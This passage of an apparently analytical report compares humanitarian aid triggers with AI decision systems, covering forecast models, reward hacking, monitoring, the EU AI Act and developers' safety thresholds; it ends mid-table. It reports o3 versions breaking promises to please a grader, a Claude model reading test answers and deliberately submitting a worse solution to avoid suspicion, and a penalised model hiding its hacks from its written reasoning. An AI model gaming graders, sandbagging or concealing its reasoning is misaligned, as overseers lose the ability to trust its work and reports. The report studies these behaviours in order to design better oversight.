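The models do best where crises are common, such as Yemen and South Sudan, and worst where they are rare, such as Burundi. More data doesn't necessarily help, since the model scored only 0.43 in Nigeria despite over 11,000 IPC test cases there. The score itself also depends on how common crises are, so a higher score doesn't always mean more skill. In Afghanistan, the model scored 0.96 with IPC data and 0.40 with FEWS NET data, but random guessing would have scored 0.91 and 0.29, because 91% of the IPC cases and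 29% of the FEWS NET cases were crises.

This pattern is awkward for anticipatory action because agencies already know that people in Yemen are hungry. They most need early warning about places that are usually fine but about to get much worse, and the models have few such cases to learn from. Machefer and colleagues also tried to predict emergencies (phase 4 or worse) and deteriorations into crisis, but both were too rare for the models to predict satisfactorily.

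Some of the study's scores use the threshold that turned out to work best for each country in the test data. An agency has to choose its threshold before the season, so it should expect somewhat worse results.

### Good predictors that may not be causes

Machefer and colleagues then asked whether the inputs that help most with prediction also cause food crises. To measure how much each input matters for prediction, they used SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs according to how far each one raised or lowered it. To estimate whether an input causes crises, they compared unusually bad months, such as those with exceptionally little rain, with other months in the same place. They compared how often a crisis followed three months later, adjusting for other factors that could explain the difference.

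The rankings by predictive value and by causal effect differed sharply. Food price levels were the most useful predictor but had no detectable effect on whether a crisis followed. Conflict events ranked lowest for prediction, yet an unusual surge in them raised the chance of a crisis by 1.7 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on the conflict database. A sudden price spike raised it by 1 point, and a severe rain shortage raised it by 1.9. Weather and crops was the only category in which the main predictor also appeared to be a cause.

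This is because a model that sorts districts by risk can use lasting differences between them, such as a long history of high prices, while an estimate of causes needs something that changes within a district. The second most useful predictor, a general index of disaster risk, changed so little within each place that the researchers couldn't estimate its effect. They couldn't estimate the effect of the number of displaced people in a country either. Both may well be causes, but the study doesn't establish whether they are.

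The causal estimates are also fairly fragile. For the IPC data, an unmeasured factor that made both the shock and the crisis about 20% to 40% more likely could explain them away. Weak local government could plausibly be such a factor.

A good predictor is enough for deciding whether and where to release money. High prices can predict hunger whether they cause it or merely accompany it, as long as the two keep occurring together. The difference matters once staff use the forecast to decide what kind of aid to give. In the model, for instance, risk rises steeply once a country has more than about 1.4 million displaced people. A government could reduce that number by closing camps and sending people home. The model would then forecast lower risk even though nobody was better fed, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

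Machefer and colleagues suggest using predictions to interpret the forecast and causal estimates to target the aid. That is better than treating a list of predictors as a list of problems to solve, but an agency also needs evidence on what each kind of aid achieves. Knowing that fighting causes hunger doesn't tell the agency, which can't stop the fighting, whether to hand out cash, grain or seed. The evidence for that choice has to come from comparing people who received each kind of aid with people who didn't.

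Past relief can make a learned model's training data misleading. If relief kept a district out of crisis in 2018, the record may show only that the district had no crisis. A model trained on that record could learn to predict low risk for such districts, and an agency that relied on it might then withdraw the help that had kept them safe.

### When the model changes under the rule

Replacing a forecasting model can change whether a trigger fires, even if the wording of the framework the government approved stays the same. Suppose a trigger fires when the forecast flow reaches 3,132. For the same flood, the old version of a flood model would forecast 3,200, and the new version, which is more accurate on most days, would forecast 3,050. The trigger would fire with the old version but not with the new one, and the officials who signed the framework might not know that anything had changed.

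Conventional models change too, and GloFAS is on its fourth version. But Google's update replaced the model's structure, its training data and some of its weather data all at once. An update like that could shift forecasts by different amounts on different rivers, in which case no single correction would fix every threshold.

Google has released an archive of what its current model would have forecast over several decades at more than a million locations, which makes it easier for designers to repeat the backtest and move the threshold. The backtest may overstate the model's accuracy, though, if the model was trained on the same years. The simplest precaution is for a framework to specify the model version it uses and require a new backtest and a new signature before anyone switches.

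A learned model is also harder to correct when it is wrong. In Malawi, the insurer could find the wrong crop setting, ask farmers about it and change it. A neural network trained on river flows has no written assumptions that someone could check and change in this way. Google has published code that closely approximates its operational system, so specialists can retrain the model and test it on their own rivers. They can discover that it underestimates floods on the Benue this way, but may not be able to identify the cause.

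For most people affected by a trigger, this may not be a great loss. A farmer in Adamawa can't check GloFAS's equations any more easily than Google's network. The farmer has to take either forecast on trust, though both can be judged by whether the floods came. The farmer could more easily question decisions that people made in ordinary language, such as how high the threshold should be, which districts to include and how much each family should get.

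A better forecast doesn't change those decisions. As in Honduras, it also can't help people outside the area the money covers. The September 2025 response covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region, according to WFP (2025).

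## How far does the precedent carry over to more capable AI?

In Adamawa, a model forecasts the river's flow, and people wrote the rule that determines when a forecast releases money. A more capable AI system could also do much of what the rule does. An AI agent (here, a language model that can use other software and carry out a task in many steps) could read field reports, decide which districts are in danger, choose what to send them and instruct a bank to pay. Experience with triggers is a good guide to only some of the risks of delegating that much.

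### Feature by feature

| Feature | Humanitarian trigger | Capable AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people delegate | Whether to act and when, and sometimes where | Potentially also who gets help, how much and of what kind |
| How they can check it in advance | They run the rule on past seasons | They test a sample of cases, and the agent may recognise a test |
| Who can influence it | Whoever supplies the data or sets the threshold | The same people, plus whoever trains the agent and anyone whose writing it reads |
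| How errors show | The payment doesn't match the need, and outsiders can often recalculate the index | The decision may come with a convincing explanation that leaves out the real reason |
| How people can stop it | They suspend the framework, and no more money goes out | They cut off its access, but it may already have placed orders and made promises |

The lessons about influence and accountability carry over best. A district that gains from reporting a bad harvest has the same reason to exaggerate whether a clerk or a language model reads the report. A family that an AI agent leaves out of an aid program will find the agent's developers at least as remote as the Red Cross's data team in The Hague.

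The comparison is weakest on testing. Chad's forecast trigger either fires or doesn't each month, so its designers can check every decision it would have made in the years for which they have data. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes an experimental planner that chooses among up to 81 aid packages for each household, which differ in type, amount, frequency and duration. For ten households, there are up to about 12 quintillion combinations. Designers can only sample what such a planner would do, and a general-purpose agent has many more possible actions. Developers may also retrain the agent between seasons, which makes earlier tests less informative.

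A further problem with backtesting a language model is that its training data may include the outcome. Suppose an agency gives a current model the rainfall data and field reports from Malawi in early 2016 and asks whether to release aid. The training data probably include articles about the insurance policy that failed to pay, so a correct answer could come from memory and would reveal little about how the model would handle next year's drought. The agency could use an older model without those articles in its training data, but that model would be much weaker. It could also let the AI make practice decisions for several seasons without releasing money, but this would take a long time because the disasters come only once in four or five years.

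### What a capable system could notice

An AI system that read ministry advice, seed records and field reports could have spotted, perhaps before the harvest failed, that Malawi's farmers were switching to maize that matured faster than the drought model assumed. An official with the same documents could have spotted it too, but nobody seems to have compared them in time. AI's advantage here is mostly that it could read all such documents for every country each week.

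Reading more widely would also make the decision less dependent on one index. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

*new odds of disaster* = *old odds* × (*chance of this evidence if a disaster is coming* / *chance of it if not*).

Suppose disasters come in one season out of five, so the odds are 1 to 4. The index stays below its threshold in 30% of disaster seasons and 90% of other seasons, so a reading below the threshold cuts the odds to a third, 1 to 12. That is a probability of about 8%, far below the 25% at which acting is worthwhile in the running example. An AI system then finds alarming field reports of a kind that appears in 70% of disaster seasons and 10% of others. If the reports and the index err independently, the reports multiply the odds by seven, to 7 to 12, or about 37%. This is above 25%, so the agency should act even though the trigger would not have fired.

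The calculation changes once local officials learn that alarming reports release money. If such reports start to appear in 40% of ordinary seasons, they multiply the odds of disaster by only 1.75, which brings the probability to about 13%. An AI system that relies on many sources reduces basis risk, but it is also easier to manipulate unless it can tell which reports to trust, because anyone can write an alarming email.

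Before today's models existed, Huynh and Kiang (2023) proposed in *AI for Anticipatory Action* that machine learning be used to predict how forecast weather will affect people. For example, software could count damaged buildings in satellite images after many storms to help estimate how much damage a given wind does. They also warned that disasters are rare and that climate change keeps producing conditions that are missing from models' training data. Poor places also tend to have the worst data, so predictions are likely to be least accurate for the people who most need them.

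A language model might cope better with a season unlike any on record, because it can draw on general knowledge about crops, markets and rivers as well as past examples. But nobody can check beforehand how well the model would handle such a season.

Even if an AI system predicts more accurately, someone still has to decide what it should predict. Huynh and Kiang point out that measuring a disaster by its economic cost favours wealthier regions. A flood that does $20,000 of damage to a $400,000 house would outrank one that destroys everything a family owns, if those belongings are worth $500. Unless someone decides that the family's loss matters more, an AI system will rank the two floods wrongly even if it estimates both losses perfectly.

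### Right once or right every time

An agent that reads thousands of reports has to read them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers repeated each question to see whether the answers stayed right.

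The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and they scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. But when a model had to be right on every try and every variant, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues note that AI has also helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous math problem about how fluids move, so skill at hard tasks does not guarantee reliability at easy ones.

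These scores probably understate the models' reliability on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. An agency might therefore have more reason to trust an AI's reading of a typed field report than its reading of a photograph of a failing crop, although the test included neither.

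Chad's drought trigger can be wrong, but because it is a fixed rule, it always gives the same answer from the same data. An AI may give different answers, though an agency could reduce these random errors by asking it three times and taking the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 2.8% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the model misreads the same report in the same way every time.

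### Choosing among more options

When an AI system uses an imperfect score to choose the best option, the winning score tends to be too high, and the error grows as the system considers more options. Suppose several options are equally good, but each one's score contains random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the higher-scoring of two options will look about 6 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 81 will look about 24 points better. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

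The adversarial variant could change more. In Colombia and Colorado, people manipulated an index that could not respond. Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to do the task, but it can also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that instead.

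The two are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved earlier and later in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse.

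Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. When the documents describe leaders who want honesty, a model that follows the company's leaders should keep the promise more often, and one that follows the grader should keep it less often.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
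|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader. The documents about the grader roughly doubled the odds that the earlier version would break its promise and multiplied the later version's odds by about 68.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders, and it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later versions of o3 again leaned further towards the grader, while their preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage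 points.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards. It doesn't show how any model would behave when allocating aid, or how the finished o3 behaves, because OpenAI adds safety training before release. The invented documents could also have had side effects. Both sets made broken promises much rarer in the earlier version, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often.

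Designers can overfit a drought trigger to its backtest, but the trigger can't look up the answers, as a capable AI agent might. Suppose an aid agency trained an agent by scoring it on the number of households it reached. An agent that sought a high score might favour households that were easy to reach and count, as staff with the same target might. The agency could compare the agent's choices with a separate measure of need, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to a test's answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

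### When the explanation improves and the behaviour doesn't

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an agency could read it to see why an AI agent had favoured one district. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what determined the choice.

A training run at Google shows how easily the link can weaken. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share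 of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126. The number the model openly discussed would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the number of unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

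In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop. The penalised run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

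Even without a penalty, a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Neither the instructions nor the written reasoning in those episodes mentioned a grader.

People also give reasons that aren't their real ones, so an agent's explanation may be no less reliable than a committee's minutes. If the Start Fund punished its committees for writing that they trusted an agency, they would probably stop writing it but keep trusting the agency. An AI is easier to investigate in one respect, because researchers can change a single fact in a case and rerun the model hundreds of times, or train two copies on opposite claims as Højmark and colleagues did. Nobody can do that to a relief official. A fixed rule is still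 easier to check than an AI or an official, because its formula is the whole reason for its decision.

### The same mistake in forty districts

An AI's average accuracy doesn't show how many places it could get wrong at once. Suppose an agency uses one model to read reports from 40 districts that all need help, and the model has a 3% chance of wrongly judging each one safe. The agency's reserve can cover three missed districts.

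If the errors are independent, the model will miss about one district on average, and there is a 3% chance that it will miss more than the three districts the reserve can cover. When that happens, it will usually miss four, so the reserve will fall short by one district. If the errors all have the same cause, such as a word for crop failure that the model misunderstands, the chance that the reserve will be too small is still 3%, but the model will then miss all 40 districts and the reserve will fall short by 37.

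The 3% is invented, and a real system would fall between those extremes. Some triggers already share a model, as OCHA's and the Red Cross's typhoon plans in the Philippines have done. But agencies that share a forecast can still choose different thresholds, combine it with different data and disagree about what to do. If they also shared the agent that made those choices, they would lose much of that variety. However, developers who found the mistake could correct it for all 40 districts at once, whereas an agency with 40 separately built triggers would have to check each one.

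### Teaching a model who should come first

Machine learning has already helped decide who receives aid. Nowak describes Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to rank households and send cash to the poorest 29%. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the people it was meant to reach. This was slightly better than choosing people by area, which would have missed 55% to 67%. Scoring households by their possessions and living conditions would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the registry this required.

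Novissi's designers had already decided to help the poorest, whereas Nowak's AllotNet is designed to learn that kind of priority from people's moral judgements. AllotNet isn't a language model and has only 23,550 adjustable numbers. Of these, 120 record how different types of people weigh different considerations and are meant for a person to read.

The judgements are supposed to come from a study called Allot. Participants work through 27 dilemmas about aid, each with a budget too small to help everyone, and the study scores every option on seven moral criteria. Nowak is keeping the criteria secret until August 2030 so that participants don't learn how the study scores their answers.

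AllotNet assumes that the population contains eight moral types. It estimates how far a participant resembles each type, then averages the types' scores for each option. The higher an option's score, the more likely the participant is to choose it. Leaving out a small correction term, the chance of choosing A over B is

exp(*score of A*) / (exp(*score of A*) + exp(*score of B*)).

Suppose one type gives 2 points for hunger and nothing for disability, and another does the reverse. A participant is 75% the hunger type and 25% the disability type. A hungry household with no disabled member scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and a well-fed household with a disabled member scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. AllotNet would then give a 73% chance that the participant will help the hungry household.

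Nobody knows real people's true weights, so such a model's estimates can't be checked against them. Nowak therefore created a simulated population whose weights he knew, with eight hidden moral types, regional differences and some deliberate favouritism towards people's own group. The simulated participants produced 104 million responses, from which AllotNet had to infer the hidden structure.

AllotNet passed all sixteen checks. It put the seven criteria in the right order and traced the favouritism mainly to one of its eight types, so designers can switch it off. It predicted about 71% of individual choices, and Nowak argues that no model could have done much better because the simulated people chose partly at random. He acknowledges that two of the checks were weaker than their titles suggest. One was meant to show that one group's answers gave a better estimate than another's, but AllotNet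 could pass even if the first group's estimate was slightly worse.

A test like this can show that a method finds a known pattern, and a method that fails on simulated people is unlikely to work on real ones. But AllotNet and the simulated participants both add up weighted criteria, so the test can't reveal a mismatch if real people think that a starving child comes first whatever the other scores. Testing Malawi's drought model on simulated farmers who all grow 120-day maize, the variety the model assumes, would have a similar flaw.

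Real data will also be much scarcer. Nowak expects several thousand comparisons from each group of participants and plans to test AllotNet against a standard statistical method for small samples. So far, he has only 206 responses from 12 people, which he treats as internal testing, and he has not trained any model on them.

AllotNet also includes a planner, which uses the learned weights to divide a budget. In the simulated world, it scored 99.4% as high as a planner that knew exactly how households would respond to aid, and 38% higher than giving everyone the same cash package. Nowak describes this as evidence that the planner searches well, not that it would help real households.

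Because the planner's objective is a written formula, Nowak could identify a serious flaw in it. The formula gives the same credit for meeting a given share of a household's needs whether the household has two members or eight. Under its cost assumptions, and ignoring fixed costs, helping eight adults costs about 3.2 times as much as helping two. Helping the larger household therefore earns less than a third as much credit per dollar, even though it costs less per person. In a language model, the same bias might show up only after someone compared thousands of its decisions.

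Nowak allows the system to build a queue for human review but not to reject anyone. In his demonstration, 272,508 simulated households couldn't meet their basic needs, and a $12 million budget helped 109,650 of them, leaving 162,858 with nothing. Unless reviewers have time to look that far down the queue, households low in it are in effect rejected without anyone having to sign the decision.

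## What do these trade-offs suggest for governing AI decision systems?

Aid agencies' experience with triggers supports six design rules for AI systems that make similar decisions. An agency should cap what the system can commit and keep a reserve outside its control. It should test the system on past seasons and alongside the existing method, and test it again after every model change. It should also log overrides and let people contest the inputs. Each rule adds expense or delay, or reduces accuracy, so an agency also has to decide how strictly to apply it.

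### Limits on the money

A framework usually fixes a trigger's payment in advance, but an AI agent could commit a whole budget because of one error. Suppose an agency has $8.5 million for a drought season and pays $500,000 per district. If the agent raises a false alarm in 17 districts in November, nothing is left for a real drought in January. A cap of $3 million a month would limit November's loss to six payments. The cap should apply to total spending over a period, because a cap on each payment would still let an agent split a large commitment into small ones.

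A cap delays aid most in the largest disasters. CERF's framework for Cuba released $4 million within minutes, and a $3 million cap would have held back $1 million of that until someone approved it. A cap also doesn't prevent misses.

A reserve can pay for emergencies that a trigger misses, as the World Bank's cash window did for Ebola in Congo. Suppose eight of 40 districts have a drought in an average year and the AI system misses two of them. If each district needs $500,000, a reserve of $1.5 million would cover both and leave enough for one more. But in a severe year, that money could have gone to three districts that the system correctly selected. Someone also has to decide who gets the reserve, which brings back some of the delay and favouritism that triggers are meant to avoid.

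### Testing before use and after every change

Before an AI system controls any money, the agency should test it on past seasons and then run it alongside the existing trigger without acting on the AI's decisions. Comparing Malawi's drought model with field reports during a practice season would have been more likely to expose its wrong crop setting than another test on past seasons.

Parallel running gives less evidence than the number of districts suggests, because neighbouring districts tend to have droughts at the same time. If each of 40 districts has a drought one year in five, two seasons should include about 16 local droughts. But if all the districts had their droughts in the same years, there would be a 64% chance of seeing none.

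Waiting can also lead to deaths. If the old trigger catches 60% of droughts and the AI system would catch 80%, about three local droughts that the AI system would have caught will get no early aid during two practice seasons. A reasonable compromise is to keep making every payment the old trigger would have made and let the AI system add districts from a small budget. The agency then risks only some false alarms.

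The agency should test the system again whenever the model changes. It could keep a file of, say, 200 past cases, run both versions on them, and have a person examine every decision that changes. If 12 decisions change and the new version is right in nine of them, it has removed nine errors and added three. The agency should still find out whether those three are misses, which are worse than false alarms.

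However, strict retesting can keep a known fault in use. The Red Cross in Madagascar revised its cyclone thresholds in under two weeks, in time for the next storm. A two-month review would have left the faulty thresholds in place. A commercial developer may also withdraw the version the agency tested. The agency therefore needs a faster procedure for urgent corrections and a simple rule to fall back on when it has no tested model.

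### Overrides and complaints

Anyone who overrides the system should record what they changed and which fact the system lacked, and later add what happened. Without these records, an agency can't tell whether its staff are like the 10% of bail judges who improved on an algorithm or the 90% who did worse.

But officials who expect punishment for recorded mistakes may write down safe reasons or stop overriding altogether. To reduce this risk, the agency could use the log to decide who keeps the power to override, without punishing single errors. In a war, a record that names a local source could also put that person in danger. Storing names separately would help.

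Affected people should also be able to contest the facts the system uses. Malawi's farmers, for example, could have corrected the crop setting. The best argument against this rule is that poverty scores were falsified in Colombia. Another is that households with more education and better connections are more likely to complain, so correcting only the records people challenge could move money away from the poorest. The agency can limit both problems by checking a random sample of all records, not just the challenged ones.

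### An invented system for drought cash

Suppose a government and an international fund share an AI system that covers 40 districts. Each month from November to March, it uses rainfall forecasts, satellite measurements of plant growth, market prices and field reports to select districts. Each selected district gets $500,000, or $50 for each of 10,000 households. The season's budget is $10 million, including a reserve of $1.5 million. Separate software makes the payments, and the AI system has no access to the bank account.

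The country also keeps its old trigger, which pays a district when plant growth falls to 80% of average. The AI system can add districts to the old trigger's list but can't remove any.

| Decision | Who may change it | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household lists and crop data | Any resident may object, and a panel with members from outside the government decides | Objections by 31 August, rulings by 30 September | The published record stands |
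| The old trigger selects a district | Two people, one each from the government and the fund, but only if the data fail a test written into the plan | 48 hours | The district is paid |
| The AI system adds districts, up to $3 million a month | The same two people, on the same grounds | 48 hours | The districts are paid |
| The AI system adds districts beyond $3 million | The fund's director may approve them | 72 hours | They wait until next month |
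| Neither selects a district | The fund's duty officer may pay it from the reserve, after recording a fact that the system lacked | 48 hours after a request | The district gets nothing |
| The developer supplies a new model | An outside reviewer may approve it after retesting | Before the switch | The tested version stays, or the old trigger runs alone |

In January, the old trigger selects two districts and the AI system adds seven. The first two cost $1 million and don't count towards the cap. Six of the additions use up the $3 million, so the seventh, which the system ranks as least urgent, waits for the director. Meanwhile, an official in a tenth district reports that locusts have eaten the crop. Rainfall and market prices don't show this yet, so the duty officer pays the district from the reserve, which falls to $1 million.

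The seventh district is the weak point because its families wait a month if the director doesn't answer, and the director has the same incentive to delay as any official who fears blame for a false alarm. Paying by default would remove that incentive, but the cap would then only delay payment by three days. The log should therefore record silence as a refusal, with the director's name.

The complaints process could be fairly cheap. If 1% of the 400,000 listed households object and each check costs $5, the checks cost $20,000. Checking another 4,000 records at random would bring the total to $40,000, or 0.4% of the budget. After the season, the fund should also survey some districts that received nothing, since few people there will know that a decision was made about them.

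### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has some similar requirements. It classes an AI system as high-risk if a public authority, or someone acting for one, uses it to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services.

The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check its data for errors and bias, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned and assessed the change in advance. Before using the system, a public body must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. It must also keep the logs for at least six months and tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them.

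Under the Act, someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it. That is weaker than a chance to contest the inputs beforehand. The Act doesn't itself require anyone to reverse a wrong decision, though other laws may, and it doesn't require a spending cap or a reserve.

Article 14 deals with human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

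- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An agency could meet these sensible conditions without showing that its overseers improve decisions, which is the evidence Ben Green wanted agencies to produce. Article 14 also does not distinguish between releasing a benefit and withholding it. In the invented system, officials may not cancel a payment on the grounds that they doubt the forecast, and a court might find that this leaves them too little power to reverse the output. The designers could cite the words "appropriate and proportionate"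 in defence of this rule, but the question is open.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

Most aid outside the EU probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act covers organisations established in the EU that use AI systems, so it can apply to a Berlin charity even when it works in Chad. But the high-risk category concerns public benefits such as social security and housing assistance, and a charity's drought payments to people abroad don't clearly fit. A model that selects municipalities also doesn't assess any individual's eligibility, and a formula written entirely by people, like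 Chad's trigger, isn't AI under the Act. UN bodies also have legal immunity.

The EU's data protection law may be more useful to a family in Chad. It covers personal data that an organisation established in the EU handles in the course of its work, even if the people live elsewhere. It restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and generally entitles people to ask for a human review and contest the result. Enforcing these rights from a village in Chad would be hard, and they may not apply if a person makes the final decision.

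### Triggers that AI developers set for themselves

AI governance also uses triggers, in the form of if-then commitments in developers' safety frameworks. If a model reaches a stated dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

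Nobody can measure that danger directly, so developers use proxies. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 25% succeed with help and 10% without, the index is the difference, 15 percentage points, and someone has to decide whether that is high enough to require safeguards.

These commitments differ from most humanitarian triggers in who controls them. The developer typically writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and pays for the safeguards. CERF also chooses its own thresholds, but it doesn't produce the weather forecasts that are compared against them.

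### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy for AI that speeds up AI research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, the company must "observe or expect" it, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

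In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speed-up below the threshold of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was more tentative. It gave a central estimate just under 2, which the company suspected was too high rather than too low, but the company still considered a figure above 2 plausible.

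METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated that one of the report's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. Anthropic's public statement of "less than 2" may therefore have been correct, but it was a poor description because it didn't show how close the 1.97 estimate was to the threshold of 2.

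In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers February 2026, METR had also criticised the previous edition for not adequately supporting its conclusion that the risk was very low.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said in a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

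Anticipatory action means acting on an expectation. By the time a doubling was measured, the research behind it would already have happened. Anthropic admits in its filing that it previously recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

The choice of index makes the delay worse, as a calculation by Ajeya Cotra suggests. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and hadn't seen the unredacted evidence. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if better methods alone doubled overall progress, those methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power hasn't changed, then

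*speed-up in methods* = √(*speed-up in labour*),

so the labour must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9. An index of research labour would therefore cross 2 well before an index of overall progress did. It would also be easier to get wrong, because the available evidence includes informal estimates by Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about 12.

The main weakness of the November decision is that outsiders can't check it. Anyone with the rainfall forecast can work out whether Chad's trigger should fire, but Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, but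 the redactions mean the public has to trust either Anthropic or METR.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic has committed to do if the threshold is met. Its plans include recording critical AI development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and doing more security research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In November, the company said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. In a humanitarian framework, the agency would have settled the response before the trigger fired.

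### Perplexity as an index

OpenAI has proposed a simpler index, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity to compare models. The essay includes OpenAI's own results.

Suppose a model reads a passage one word at a time and gives the four words that come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256. Perplexity is the inverse of their geometric mean, which here is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss.

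On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity as the shared measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh for an opening proposal, but the measure can't work as a trigger until it has a threshold and a consequence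 for crossing it.

A METR employee quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks perplexity is a better measure than computing power, since much recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that perplexity is an excellent research tool. He published Anthropic's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), but described three drawbacks of using perplexity as a limit.

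The most serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
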